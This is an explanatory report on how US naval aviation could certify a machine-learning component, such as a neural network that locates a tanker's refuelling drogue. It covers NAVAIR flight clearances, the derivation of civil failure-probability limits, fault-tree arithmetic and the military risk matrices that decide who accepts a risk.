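# Airworthiness certification of machine-learning functions in naval aviation: what a failure probability means for a learned component

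## Flight clearance in naval aviation and what a learned component is

Airworthiness is the ability of an aircraft to safely begin, sustain and end flight within its prescribed use and limits. Before an aircraft flies, an authority must be satisfied that it is airworthy, usually based partly on numerical evidence. Engineers estimate how often a pump or a generator will fail per flight hour and weigh that estimate against the harm a failure could do. The US Navy does this work for its own aircraft. It now also has engineers working on functions that are fitted to example data by machine learning instead of being written out as a program. The result is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers. One such network would locate the drogue, the basket at the end of a tanker aircraft's hose, in a camera image so that an uncrewed aircraft could steer its refuelling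 probe into the basket.

An engineer who wants permission to fly that network must state how often it may be dangerously wrong about the drogue's position, then show that it is wrong no more often than that. This is routine for a generator, because generators wear out and a manufacturer can run a few hundred of them and count the failures. A network doesn't wear out, and it can place the drogue two metres from its true position while the camera, processor and wiring all work perfectly, so it is not obvious what the engineer should count.

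### Who clears naval aircraft to fly

Civil aircraft in the United States need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but military aircraft generally do not. *AIRWorks* (2023), a Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) briefing on clearances for uncrewed aircraft, explains that government agencies certify the aircraft they operate, and that the FAA's jurisdiction over their flights in US airspace is limited to air traffic control. NAVAIR's commander is the certifying authority for the Navy and the Marine Corps. According to Navarro's *Above and Beyond* (2025), a Naval Postgraduate School study of how the Navy might certify an airship, the commander delegates the daily work to the director of NAVAIR's Airworthiness and CYBERSAFE Office. That office must approve every aircraft the two services own or lease, whether or not it carries a pilot.

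The rules are in NAVAIR Instruction 13034.1G, dated 1 June 2022. According to a summary on the procurement website HigherGov (2022), the instruction cancelled the previous edition and a separate process manual from 2016. Navarro still treated 13034.1G as the governing edition in June 2025. The cancelled manual remains useful for its detail.

The office issues a flight clearance, which NAVAIR's manual (2016) defined as a formal document that gives assurance of airworthiness and ensures that the right people have identified and accepted the safety risk. *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022) describes each phase of the clearance cycle. The programme first fixes the exact configuration it wants assessed and the activity it wants cleared, which may be only a bench test. Technical specialists in each field (structures, propulsion, software and so on) then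 settle the criteria and standards the system has to meet, and the analysis, model or test that will prove it meets each one, known as the method of compliance. The test team gathers the data, and the specialists compare it with the standards and can require more from the programme.

When a system misses a standard, the specialists describe the shortfall as a hazard, and the programme looks for ways to reduce it, such as a redesign, a speed limit or a warning in the operator's manual. An official of suitable rank then accepts or refuses the residual risk. Under the 2016 manual, the fleet or test unit that would fly the aircraft also had to concur when the risk was high or serious. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), which binds all the services, keeps the same order. The assessment comes first and may end without an approval, and nobody flies until the responsible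 authority has accepted the residual risk and issued the approval.

A flight clearance is narrow, which matters for learned components. NAVAIR's manual limited each clearance to the configuration and flight envelope named in it, and listed changes that called for another review. These included software revisions, even to systems that only feed data to the flight controls, as a drogue-finding network does. The manual also allowed "green box" clearances, which let a test team change software versions freely. These were generally limited to software that did not interface with the aircraft's primary systems, so a team that retrained its drogue network every week was unlikely to be able to use one.

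Second, a clearance does not guarantee that the equipment will do its job; the manual expressly excluded that guarantee. A network that fails to find the drogue on nine approaches out of ten, and reports each failure, would be useless to a squadron but might still be safe. Airworthiness is at issue if, on the tenth approach, the network confidently outputs the wrong position.

### Interim and permanent clearance

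An interim flight clearance covers tests, demonstrations and other temporary or non-standard flying. NAVAIR issues it as a naval message in seven paragraphs: the aircraft and subject, the configuration, the limits, the procedures and warnings, the period of validity, the points of contact, and other remarks. A permanent flight clearance covers ordinary fleet use. It consists of the aircraft's standing manuals, one with its operating procedures and limits and another with the data for its weapons and mission systems.

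A new system normally moves from one to the other in stages. Lyon describes successive turns of the assessment cycle, each supporting a wider clearance, from the bench to the laboratory, ground, flight test and finally the fleet. The flight-test envelope is normally larger than the permanent one, Lyon explains, because a test aircraft carries special instruments and a room of engineers watches its key measurements during the flight. A fleet aircraft has neither.

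A successful demonstration does not establish that an aircraft qualifies for permanent flight clearance. Uncrewed aircraft took part in drogue refuelling in a 2006 programme run by NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and again in the Navy's X-47B programme in 2015. Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, point out that both programmes flew under interim clearances, with numerous precautions and a human supervising or taking part. They write that the Navy has no method for certifying an uncrewed aircraft to refuel autonomously, and they want a route to permanent clearance without all those precautions.

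For uncrewed aircraft, NAVAIR's 2023 briefing gives a target of at most one aircraft lost per 100,000 flight hours in the category with the fewest restrictions on where it may fly, and at most one per 10,000 in the next category. For aircraft outside both categories, the loss rate may be higher or unknown, so NAVAIR assumes a crash will happen and sets limits in their clearances to protect people and property. These figures cover aircraft losses from all causes, so the designer of a drogue sensor cannot determine from them what share of the losses the sensor may cause.

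### The qualified human

The process assumes that a qualified person operates or supervises the aircraft. The Department of Defense requires its operators to hold a pilot's rating or a qualification for uncrewed aircraft. Costello and Xu call the presence of a human the one overarching assumption behind the standards NAVAIR's specialists use. They and others in the field describe a human as "in the loop" when the system needs a person's input to do its job, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in.

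The person matters to the safety case because people catch things that no one thought to test, and because the Navy has a separate way of gaining confidence in them. Lyon gives the example of student pilots, who must complete six engagements by day and six by night when they first learn to refuel, while an instructor judges their performance. No one requires a probability per flight hour that the student will misjudge the drogue's position, and twelve engagements would be far too few to establish one. When a network locates the drogue instead, that judgement becomes a function of the aircraft's equipment, and the specialists who assess equipment require a different sort of evidence. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) reports on a two-day summit in June 2021 at which government, industry and university specialists considered this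 case, assuming that no human would be in or on the loop.

### Error, failure, failure condition and hazard

Safety engineers use four words more strictly than everyday speech does.

An *error* is a mistake a person makes in a requirement, a design, a piece of code or the handling of the aircraft. For example, someone preparing training images for the drogue network makes an error if they mark the rim of the basket when they were instructed to mark its centre.

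A *failure* is an event after which an item can no longer work as intended. For example, the camera's sensor chip burns out and the picture goes black.

A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. One example is the guidance computer receiving a wrong drogue position, without warning, during the last few feet of the approach. A burnt-out chip, a loose connector or a mislabelled photograph could each cause this condition. Engineers rank a failure condition by its worst credible effect.

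A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. The term is used mainly in military practice, where risk is assessed for each hazard. The receiving aircraft closing on the tanker with too little separation is a hazard, and the collision that might follow is a mishap.

The vocabulary fits a learned component awkwardly. Suppose every label was right, the code has no bugs and the camera works, but the network still outputs a position two metres off because low sun on the hose produced an image unlike any in its training. No part has stopped working, since the network never worked for that image. It is hard to say who made a mistake, though the gap in the training images could be called a development error. The failure condition still exists, but an engineer who counted only broken parts would record no failure. Machine-learning specialists also use "error" differently,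 to mean the distance between a network's output and the true value. In that sense a network makes some error on almost every image, most of it harmless.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. The drogue network, for example, takes in an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. In the case that Costello and Adams describe, it outputs a short list of numbers giving the drogue's position in three dimensions, which goes to the computer that manages the aircraft's flight. The network calculates this output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results together with a constant, applies a simple fixed rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results on. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, and there may be millions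 of them. In symbols, the component is a function *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the image, *θ* is the set of parameters and *y* is the position.

A programmer decides on the number and arrangement of the layers. Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. They start out as more or less random values, and *training* adjusts them. The developers collect images for which they know the drogue's true position, run them through the network and measure how far off each output is. Their measure, called the loss, is typically an average over the *N* training images:

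*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of the squared distances between *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*) and the true position *yᵢ*.

The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce *L*, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers also check that the network does well on images they kept out of training. Training produces a file of numbers, not a rule that a person could read. These numbers give a small average distance on the training images, but a few individual distances can still be very large.

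When the developers are satisfied, they *freeze* the network, and *θ* stays constant from then on. They convert the file to suit the aircraft's processor. This often involves rounding the parameters to fewer digits, so the converted version needs its own testing. The frozen file then goes onto the aircraft as software with a version number, and it does not learn in flight. If the developers later retrain it on new images, the result is a different version, which may behave differently on images that the old version handled well.

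### Deterministic but hard to predict

Naval papers commonly describe such components as non-deterministic, and the word causes confusion. Costello and Adams define a deterministic system as one that always produces the same output for a given input. They define a non-deterministic system as one that has several potential outputs for a single input and whose exact behaviour nobody can predict from the input conditions. They say autonomous functions are typically non-deterministic. Costello and Xu use the term to mean only that a system's behaviour is unpredictable.

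The longer definition treats repeatability and predictability as one property, but a frozen network is only repeatable. Given the same image twice, it does the same arithmetic with the same parameters and computes the same position. The output can vary if the processor adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run, which can alter the last decimal places, or if the network draws random numbers on purpose, as chatbots usually do when choosing their next word. A drogue sensor does not need random draws, and its designers can fix the order of the sums.

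Two approaches behind the same tanker, at the same height on the same afternoon, never produce the same pixels, so the component's outputs differ. The label stuck because people describe the conditions by tanker, height and time of day, which leave out the differences in pixels. To someone watching from the control room, the component therefore seems to behave differently under identical conditions.

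Engineers have no specification from which they could work out the network's output beforehand. With an ordinary rule, such as closing a valve if fuel pressure falls below 20 pounds per square inch, a tester can write down the correct response to a reading of 19 before running anything, and can see from the code that 15 will take the same path. A requirement for the network can state how close to the truth the output has to be, but engineers can only find out what the output will be for a given image by running the network. A good result on one image does not guarantee a good result on a similar image with a little more glare.

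The test team also cannot run every image. Lyon calls the range of possible inputs near-infinite. A black-and-white camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce so many different images that the number has about 740,000 digits. Almost all of them are meaningless speckle, but the ones that could show a drogue are still far too many to test. Costello and Xu write that NAVAIR's present processes call for tests of all possible conditions, which would take a prohibitive amount of time and money for an autonomous system.

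A dangerous output from a frozen network is a systematic fault, so it recurs whenever the network receives the image that triggers it. Running one image a thousand times gives the same answer every time, and the last 999 runs add no information. An engineer who believes that the network behaves randomly may treat its mistakes as random failures, like generator breakdowns, and expect to learn their rate by repeating a test. Because the fault is repeatable, accident investigators can play the recorded images through the same version on the ground and should get the same wrong position.

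## How a failure condition is given a maximum probability

NAVAIR's loss targets cover the whole aircraft. Civil regulators have a method for deriving a maximum probability for each dangerous condition from a whole-aircraft accident rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, contains the current US version for large aeroplanes. The circular does not bind the Navy, which sets its own figures.

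Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, supply much of the working detail. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods. The FAA accepts both as ways to comply with its rule but requires neither.

### Listing functions and ranking their failures

The work starts early in the design with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, then what each system has to do, and ask how each function could fail. The aircraft-level list does not depend on how the design will carry out the functions. For example, "give the guidance computer the drogue's position" is a function whether a neural network, a laser or a person at a console performs it.

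A function can stop working or give wrong output, and it matters a great deal whether anyone notices. The reported drogue position might disappear with a warning, or it might freeze at its last value or be two metres off with no warning. A false warning might also interrupt a good approach. Engineers treat these as separate failure conditions and take account of the phase of flight, since an aircraft half a mile behind the tanker has time to recover.

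They then rank each condition by its effect on the aircraft and on people. If the position disappears with a warning, the aircraft can back away and try again, so the condition might be minor. A wrong position without a warning in the last few feet could make the aircraft hit the tanker and kill its crew, which would be catastrophic under the civil classes.

The ranking is a judgement, and the FAA wants experienced engineers to make it. They must consider anything that could soften or worsen the effect, including weather, other systems that still work, and the crew's ability to notice and respond. The FAA does not think it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the crew can recognise a failure and the response isn't too demanding, the analyst may assume that they deal with it. The analyst cannot make that assumption for an aircraft that nobody is controlling or supervising, so the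 same sensor failure may be put in a more severe class.

For a wrong output, someone also has to decide how large an error is dangerous. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules and guidance for large aeroplanes, sets this threshold for attitude displays, which show pilots the aircraft's pitch and bank. The guidance generally treats an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as dangerous, and such an error without a warning should be "extremely remote". A drogue sensor needs a similar threshold, perhaps ten centimetres or half a metre, before anyone can give a probability of exceeding it.

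### The figures for large aeroplanes

Once a condition has a class, the engineer reads its maximum probability from a table. The FAA's current version, in slightly shortened form, is:

| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability | Upper limit, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | No requirement |
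| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of capability or margin | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or margin | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or workload that makes their performance unreliable | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
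| Catastrophic | Normally destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA treats each limit as approximate, meaning "on the order of" the stated figure. It can accept a calculated result up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and up to twice the limit for major ones. Minor conditions do not require a calculated probability, and for major ones a good service record or a reasoned argument is often enough. EASA's rule uses the same words for the three most severe classes, and the FAA describes its terms and figures as harmonised with the European guidance.

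The probability terms also have qualitative definitions, based on the life of a whole fleet. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the total life of all aeroplanes of a type, while an extremely improbable condition is not expected to occur at all. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 airliners and each flies 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 50 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour would then occur about five times. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, there would be about a 5 percent chance of it occurring at all.

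### Where one in a billion came from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, and reasoned that all the systems on the new aircraft together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

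The Concorde standard put no number on an individual catastrophic condition. But to check the total, an analyst had to work out the probability of every hazard on the aircraft and add them up, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. The later British requirements therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

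10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 1/10 due to systems = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values ever since.

The accident rate and the one-tenth share were rough estimates from experience. The count of one hundred conditions was a convention, and Sassofia (2024), a training company, still describes it as "assumed, arbitrarily". Dividing the total of 10⁻⁷ equally among them was also a convention. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, would meet every limit in the table but exceed the original total threefold.

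The FAA says that its maximum probabilities, including 10⁻⁹, are not accident-rate goals or expectations. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of slides for a working group on air taxis and similar aircraft, puts US scheduled airline flying from 2010 to 2020 at about 192 million hours, with 16 deaths. A total limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would have allowed about 19 severe accidents from system failures alone in that time, so airliners have done much better than the limit requires. The FAA says it keeps its values because the service record has been acceptable. It credits that record to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as to the numbers, so the contribution of 10⁻⁹ can't be determined from the record.

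### Looser limits for small aeroplanes

The same derivation gives a higher limit for light aircraft. NASA's slides start from a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for small single-engine aeroplanes flying in cloud or poor visibility. They again attribute a tenth of that rate to systems but assume only ten catastrophic conditions, so the limit for each is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit for an airliner.

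The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (AC 23.1309-1E, 2011) sorts small aeroplanes into four classes with different probability limits. For commuter aeroplanes, an "extremely improbable" failure condition is still one that no one expects in the life of the whole fleet. For the other classes, the FAA accepts a higher probability for such a condition.

Its reasons are largely practical. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in light aircraft, and equipment such as terrain warnings and better displays can help pilots decide well. A single set of requirements for every aeroplane would have made that equipment too expensive for many owners. A study of an FAA demonstration programme in Alaska found that the four classes brought a significant safety benefit and lower accident rates. A looser limit on how often a display may fail can therefore make flying safer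 if it leads to more aircraft carrying the display.

EASA was stricter with air taxis. Its special condition for vertical take-off aircraft sets a maximum probability of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures in the "Enhanced" category, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The maximum for a given severity is partly a policy decision about the kind of aircraft and its use.

### What "average per flight hour" means

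The FAA defines a failure condition's average probability per flight hour as the number of times it is expected to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. In practice, analysts calculate the probability that the condition occurs on a typical flight of average length and divide it by that length in hours.

For a part with a constant failure rate *λ*, the probability of failure within a time *t* is 1 − exp(−*λt*), which is about *λt* when *λt* is small. A part with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore has about a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing on a two-hour flight. Analysts use the rate for the middle of a part's life, after manufacturing defects have caused early failures and before the part wears out.

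The relevant time can be much longer than a flight. *Exposure time* runs from when an item was last known to be working to when it will next be known to be working. If a backup can fail silently and mechanics test it every 100 hours, it could have failed almost 100 hours before anyone notices, so the analyst has to use the full 100 hours between tests.

Averaging over a whole flight can also understate a risk that is confined to a short part of it. Suppose a drogue sensor has a 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a dangerously wrong position on each approach, and the aircraft makes one approach in a five-hour flight. Dividing by five gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A ten-hour flight would halve that figure, although the approach would be just as dangerous. The FAA does not allow this averaging for conditions that matter only in certain phases of flight. The analyst must calculate the probability per flight and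 divide it by one hour, however long the flight lasts, so the sensor's figure stays at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The calculation also includes conditions outside the aircraft. The FAA normally requires a probability of 1 for conditions the aeroplane is designed to meet, such as flight in cloud. For some others it publishes accepted values, including 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing. A manufacturer who wants to use a different value needs statistically valid data or service experience to support it. The published list has no entry for low sun on a refuelling hose, so a team that wanted to assign it a probability below 1 would have to collect the data.

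### Dividing the limit among components

The maximum probability applies to a failure condition of an aircraft function. Individual parts have limits only when engineers divide that probability among them, usually with a *fault tree*. The analyst puts the failure condition at the top of the tree and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

If any one of several failures can cause the failure condition, the analyst draws an OR gate and adds their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If all of the failures must happen to cause it, the analyst draws an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

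Take an uncrewed aircraft that would crash if it steered by a wrong attitude without warning. A sensor and a processor produce the attitude, and a separate monitor checks it and raises a warning if it is wrong. Suppose the following, with invented rates:

- The sensor produces a wrong attitude 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour.
- The processor corrupts the attitude 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour.
- The monitor fails silently 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and technicians test it before each two-hour flight.

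A failure of either the sensor or the processor can make the attitude reading wrong, so an OR gate combines them. Their rates add up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10⁻⁴ per two-hour flight. The monitor has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during the flight. The dangerous condition requires both a wrong reading and a failed monitor, so an AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, giving 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

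The design just meets the catastrophic limit, although none of its parts has a failure rate close to one in a billion hours. If the technicians tested the monitor only every ten hours, the probability that it had failed could reach 10⁻⁴. The result would then rise to 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the same hardware would no longer meet the limit.

Designers also run this calculation in reverse. They start from the limit, choose an arrangement of parts and give each part a share. In an FAA example, a catastrophic condition requires one silent failure and one further failure. If the silent failure is present with probability 1/1,000, the other may occur about 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or ten times as often if the silent failure is ten times rarer. The failure rate required of a drogue network therefore depends on what else in the aircraft would catch its mistakes.

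*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an example of a probability limit for a learned component. Its illustrative hazard table covers an autonomous aircraft that uses a camera to land. The table classes an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach. It classes the neural network's failure to detect the runway as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The network's limit is less strict because the network does not operate the controls, and conventional systems bound and monitor its output.

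Their maximum probability of 10⁻⁴ is less strict than the 10⁻⁵ in the FAA's table for a major condition. The entry also covers only the case where the network misses a runway. Reporting a runway in the wrong place with high confidence is a different failure condition, and probably a worse one.

### Common causes

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the failures are independent. In the attitude example, suppose one in a thousand faults that corrupt the attitude also disables the monitor, perhaps because both draw on the same power supply. That path alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times the limit. A more reliable monitor would not help, because a fault in the shared supply would still disable it.

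The FAA gives leaking fluids, local fires, loss of power and sensors that feed several systems as examples of common causes, and describes three studies for finding them. A *zonal safety analysis* examines which items are next to each other in each part of the aircraft. A *particular risk analysis* traces everything that outside events such as bird strikes and lightning could each damage. A *common mode analysis* tests the assumption of independence directly, and covers shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance.

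Shared design mistakes are the hardest to deal with in a learned component. Two copies of a frozen network that receive the same image compute the same position, so when one is wrong, both are. If one copy is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000, so is the pair. An analyst who multiplied 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴ would underestimate the probability by a factor of 10,000. Networks trained on different images might make different mistakes, but the manufacturer would have to show that they do. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent.

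### Why meeting the limit is not enough

In addition to the 10⁻⁹ limit, both the FAA and EASA require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Designers have to assume that any one element can fail on any flight, even a part with a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. The FAA does excuse failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not occur, but it forbids using probabilities to make that case. If a drogue network were the only source of position, and a malfunction in it could by itself cause a fatal collision, the design would break the civil rule regardless of its test results.

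The FAA and EASA also limit hidden failures. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophic condition and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must be no more than 1/1,000, and the remaining risk once it is present must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA's circular gives an example fault tree with seven combinations of failures, which together have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. This is within the catastrophic limit, but three of the seven combinations break the extra limits. In one of them, a part that fails 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour goes 1,000 hours between checks, so the probability that it has failed reaches 4/1,000, above the cap. The design therefore does not comply, even though the other failure is rare enough to bring the probability of the combination down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

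Passing all of these tests is not enough to show that a design is acceptable. The FAA says that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Failure-rate data are seldom precise, and manufacturers have to justify their assumptions or build in extra margin. The FAA's original 1982 circular described the calculations as a supplement to the judgement of the agency's pilots and engineers. According to Durand and colleagues, EASA takes a similar position on learned components, requiring both an estimate of the failure probability and other evidence.

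The FAA also restricts the figures to "statistically controllable" contributors, and the failure rates used in the calculation describe hardware. The FAA accepts development assurance for mistakes in requirements, design and code in systems too complex to test exhaustively. Development assurance is a programme of planned checks that are stricter when the possible effect is more severe. In the attitude example, the processor's 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour covers a failing chip but not a bug in its program. A tree built this way would likewise have no entry for the drogue network's mistake in low sun.

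## How the US military and the Navy set and accept risk

The US military services use one standard, MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), to rate the dangers of their equipment, including aircraft, ships, missiles and ammunition. Like civil engineers, engineers who use it consider how bad a mishap would be and how likely it is. They then assign each hazard a risk level, instead of applying a maximum probability for each severity class as in the civil table. The risk level determines which official must accept the risk before people or equipment are exposed to it.

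The standard, MIL-STD-882E, is old and under review. The current version includes amendments from September 2023, known as Change 1, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing by DeLuca and Vega (2024), links those amendments to a plan for reducing harm to civilians and reports that a technical group found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force is to prepare a successor, 882F, if a joint working group recommends one and the Department's standardization council approves. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in safety rules for one of its test centres.

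### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

An engineer starts with a hazard, asks what mishap it could lead to, and puts the mishap in one of four severity categories:

| Category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
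| Marginal | One or more lost work days | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Less than $100,000 |

Either injury or financial loss is enough to put a mishap in a category, and a third scale covers environmental damage. The loss of a $50 million uncrewed aircraft at sea is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. A single death is also catastrophic, whereas the FAA's table puts a small number of deaths in the hazardous class.

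The engineer then chooses a probability level. The standard defines the levels in words and gives example figures in an optional appendix. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), a bulletin for its own aircraft programmes, has different figures:

| Level | Meaning for a single item | Example figures in the standard | Air Force figures, per flight hour or sortie |
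|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 10⁻¹ or more | 10⁻³ or more |
| Probable | Will occur several times | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Improbable | May be assumed not to occur | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁶ |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Training and warnings can never earn a hazard that level.

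The example figures in the standard have no fixed unit. They can be per flight hour, per missile firing, per mile or per lifetime of one item, and each programme must document its choice. The Department prefers representative data on how often a hazard occurs, but calls it "necessary and appropriate" to rely on the verbal descriptions when there are none. An engineer with no usable failure data for a drogue network could therefore call a dangerous error "remote" on judgement alone. The Air Force asks engineers in this position to consider the matching numerical range and record their reasons.

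Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

No cell in the risk matrix is marked "unacceptable". A catastrophic hazard is never rated below medium, however rare it is, because the bottom row has no lower limit. A hazard with a 9 × 10⁻⁷ chance per hour of destroying the aircraft gets the same rating as one at the civil limit of 10⁻⁹, although it is 900 times as likely.

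Before anyone accepts a risk, the programme has to try to reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do this. The best is to choose a design without the hazard, for example by using a sensor that doesn't depend on a learned component. Next come changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, such as a slower approach to the drogue, followed by safety devices, such as an automatic retreat when two sensors give conflicting readings. Warnings come fourth, and procedures and training last. The Department advises against relying only on procedures, training and similar measures when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

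### Why the unit matters

The same probability per flight hour can mean very different losses, depending on how many hours are flown. In a U.S. Air Force example, a hazard that destroys an aircraft with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour rates as high risk. A 100-hour test programme has about a one in a thousand chance of losing an aircraft to this hazard, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would lose an average of one aircraft a year.

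Take an illustrative fleet of 70 uncrewed aircraft, each of which flies 6,000 hours in its life, with a catastrophic hazard that has a rate of one in a million per flight hour:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 6,000 hours × 70 aircraft = 0.42 expected events

The fleet then has about a 34 percent chance of at least one such event, compared with 0.6 percent for a single aircraft over its life.

The hazard's place in the matrix depends on which of these figures the engineer uses, so a probability level means little until the programme has stated its unit. Per flight hour, 10⁻⁶ is at the bottom of the remote band, so the risk is serious, and a slightly lower estimate would make it medium. Per aircraft lifetime, 0.006 is "occasional" under the standard's example figures, and the risk is high. Per fleet lifetime, 0.34 is "frequent", and the risk is also high.

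The Air Force lets its programmes rate hazards per flight hour or per sortie. It encourages programmes with crewed aircraft to use sorties, which is stricter because the average flight of these aircraft lasts more than an hour. Programmes whose uncrewed aircraft fly for many hours at a time may justifiably use flight hours. A few hazards have their own units. Engineers rate weapon release per release. They rate ejection seats both per use and per flight hour or sortie, and use the worse result.

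The bulletin has no special unit for a refuelling approach. If the drogue network is dangerously wrong on one approach in 100,000, and the aircraft makes one approach in a ten-hour sortie, the rate is 10⁻⁵ per sortie or 10⁻⁶ per hour. A catastrophic hazard falls in the high band at the first rate and in the serious band at the second.

For high and serious risks, the Air Force also requires an estimate of *projected losses*, the number of aircraft, lives and dollars likely to be lost to the hazard over a stated period. An official who sees "0.42 aircraft over the life of the fleet" has a better idea of what they are accepting than one who sees only "serious".

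### Limits on losing an aircraft

The matrix rates hazards one at a time. Some military authorities also set a target for the total risk of losing an aircraft. NAVAIR's target for the least restricted uncrewed aircraft is one loss per 100,000 flight hours.

NATO's STANAG 4671 is an airworthiness code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. It allows a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition and about 10⁻⁵ for all of them combined. An uncontrolled crash that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. For crewed aircraft, UK military rules have traditionally set a stricter design target of about 10⁻⁶ per flying hour for a loss from all technical faults combined.

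Over the illustrative fleet's 420,000 hours, the NATO total would allow about four losses and the UK figure would allow 0.42. The NAVAIR target would also allow about four, but from all causes, so it would allow fewer losses from technical failures than the NATO total does.

Military authorities accept more losses of uncrewed aircraft largely because nobody is aboard. NAVAIR's *Airworthiness and CYBERSAFE Process Manual* (2016), since cancelled, stated that these aircraft may have a higher probability of catastrophic failure than crewed ones. That reasoning is weaker for aerial refuelling, in which the uncrewed aircraft flies close behind a tanker that may have a crew. A probability limit that is acceptable for a crash at sea may be far too loose for a collision with the tanker.

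### Who accepts the risk

Under the Department of Defense's 2015 acquisition rules, the programme manager accepted low and medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepted serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official accepted high risks. The Department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) later replaced the systems-engineering part of those rules. In the Navy, the top acquisition official is the Assistant Secretary for research, development and acquisition, who is the authority for high risks under a U.S. Navy system-safety instruction. As in NAVAIR's clearance process, users must also agree to serious and high risks.

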